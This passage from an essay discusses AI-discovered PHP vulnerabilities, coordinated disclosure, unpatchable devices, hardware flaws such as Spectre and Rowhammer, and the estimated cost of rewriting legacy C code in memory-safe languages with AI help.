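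On 26 October, the PHP project released new versions to fix a flaw in Brotli, a Google compression library that PHP can use. In November, the security firm Depthfirst used one of the leading AI models to find phpAfterShell, which gives attackers another way to reach the same result as the October flaws (Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). A fix was available by 24 November, and there was no sign of attacks by then, according to The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability* (2026). It was PHP's third urgent update in about five weeks.

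OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling such discoveries is to confirm and fix the flaw, warn the organisations most at risk, work with governments, prepare updates for products that contain the software, and help people install them. Maintainers decide who hears first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). The last stage is the most welcome, since labs have mostly left installation to others. The second and fourth stages will share the secret with more people, which is how the PHP release went wrong.

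### Machines and chips beyond the reach of patches

Many machines never get a patch. The firewalls that Dream investigated contained PHP, but their owners couldn't install PHP's own update and had to rely on Palo Alto Networks for one. Most owners probably didn't know they were running PHP. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the Swedish firm Detectify, told The Record that the danger lay in "the systems you've forgotten", such as an old marketing site or a device with PHP built in.

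The best protection for these machines is to keep strangers from reaching them. Each of the breached firewalls had its management page open to the internet, which the manufacturer advises against. Attackers were also able to tamper with refrigeration controllers at roughly 700 French supermarkets because the controllers could be reached remotely. A lab could pay an organisation that already scans the internet, so that it looks for such pages and warns their owners. That would cost far less than finding new flaws, although many owners would ignore the warning.

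Some flaws are in the hardware. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts running them. In 2018 researchers showed that this guessing can leave traces that let one program infer another's secrets, a family of flaws called Spectre. Software fixes can reduce the danger but slow the processor somewhat. A complete repair needs new chips, and cloud companies keep their servers for about six years.

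Rowhammer is another hardware flaw, in which reading one row of a chip's memory cells very rapidly can change the data in neighbouring rows. Memory makers added protections, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed them. In 2025 a University of Toronto team bypassed them on an Nvidia graphics processor, the type of chip that runs AI models, and ruined a model's accuracy by changing a single bit. Nvidia's recommended protection slowed some AI work by up to 10%.

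AI labs buy so many chips that they have unusual influence over chip makers, and they have a reason to use it because their own models are at risk. They could make resistance to Rowhammer a condition of large orders and pay outsiders to test for it. This would also protect other buyers of the same chips.

### Rewriting old code

Many of these flaws are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it has no right to use. For example, it might read past the end of a list or go on using memory that it has already given back. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go, Java and Python prevent such mistakes, mostly through automatic checks. C and C++ leave it to the programmer to avoid them, and nearly all older internet software, including Linux, Nginx, Apache and OpenSSL, is written in those two languages.

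PHP code is memory-safe, but the engine that runs it is written in C. Both October flaws were memory errors in that engine, and Heartbleed was a memory error in OpenSSL. Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. Rewriting this software in a memory-safe language would remove most such flaws at once, including those nobody has found. It would not remove logic errors. Log4Shell was in a library written in Java, which is memory-safe. phpAfterShell concerns how PHP treats saved data, so a rewrite might well have reproduced it.

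The best-known proposal for converting important code to Rust on a large scale is *The Great Refactor*, which the Institute for Progress published in 2025. It would have the US government give about $100 million to a new non-profit, which would use AI to convert 100 million lines by 2030.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a model rewrites a runtime with a million lines of C, each line needs ten tokens, and the model rewrites everything ten times before the result passes its tests. Writing those 100 million tokens costs $5,000 at $50 per million. If the model reads 53 tokens for each one it writes, as Claude did in Endor Labs' test, reading adds at most $53,000. Reviewing the result at 200 lines an hour would take a person 5,000 hours and cost $750,000 at $150 an hour.

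| Lines of code | Model use | Human review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $58,000 | $750,000 | $808,000 |
| 100 million | $5.8 million | $75 million | $81 million |

Review makes up 93% of the cost. Anthropic's $35 million in credits would cover the model use for about 600 million lines, but reviewing them would cost $450 million. Reviewing even the Institute's 100 million lines would take one person about 280 years, and the reviewers would need to know both the old program and Rust. Replacing most of the reading with automatic tests or mathematical proofs would cut the total cost sharply, so finding a way to do that is probably the most useful problem for a lab to work on.

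The table leaves out everything that depends on the old code. Outside developers have written many extensions that rely on the internals of PHP's engine, and fear of breaking them had already delayed a much smaller fix for two years. PHP's maintainers would also have to learn the new version well enough to judge changes to it. If they didn't want it, a lab would be left with a second version of PHP that someone had to maintain indefinitely.

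Google's experience with Android suggests a gentler approach, which is to write new code in memory-safe languages and leave most of the old code alone. As Android's developers did this, memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google explained that most flaws are in recent code, because people find and fix the older ones over time. AI has weakened that explanation by repeatedly finding flaws that are decades old, and PHP's dated from 2012 at the latest. A sensible compromise would be to use safe languages for all new code and rewrite only the old parts that handle data from strangers, starting with projects whose maintainers ask for it.

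A rewritten program protects only the servers that install it. In October, 7.7% of PHP sites were running version 5, which has had no official updates since 2018. Their owners are no more likely to install an engine written in Rust than a newer version of PHP.
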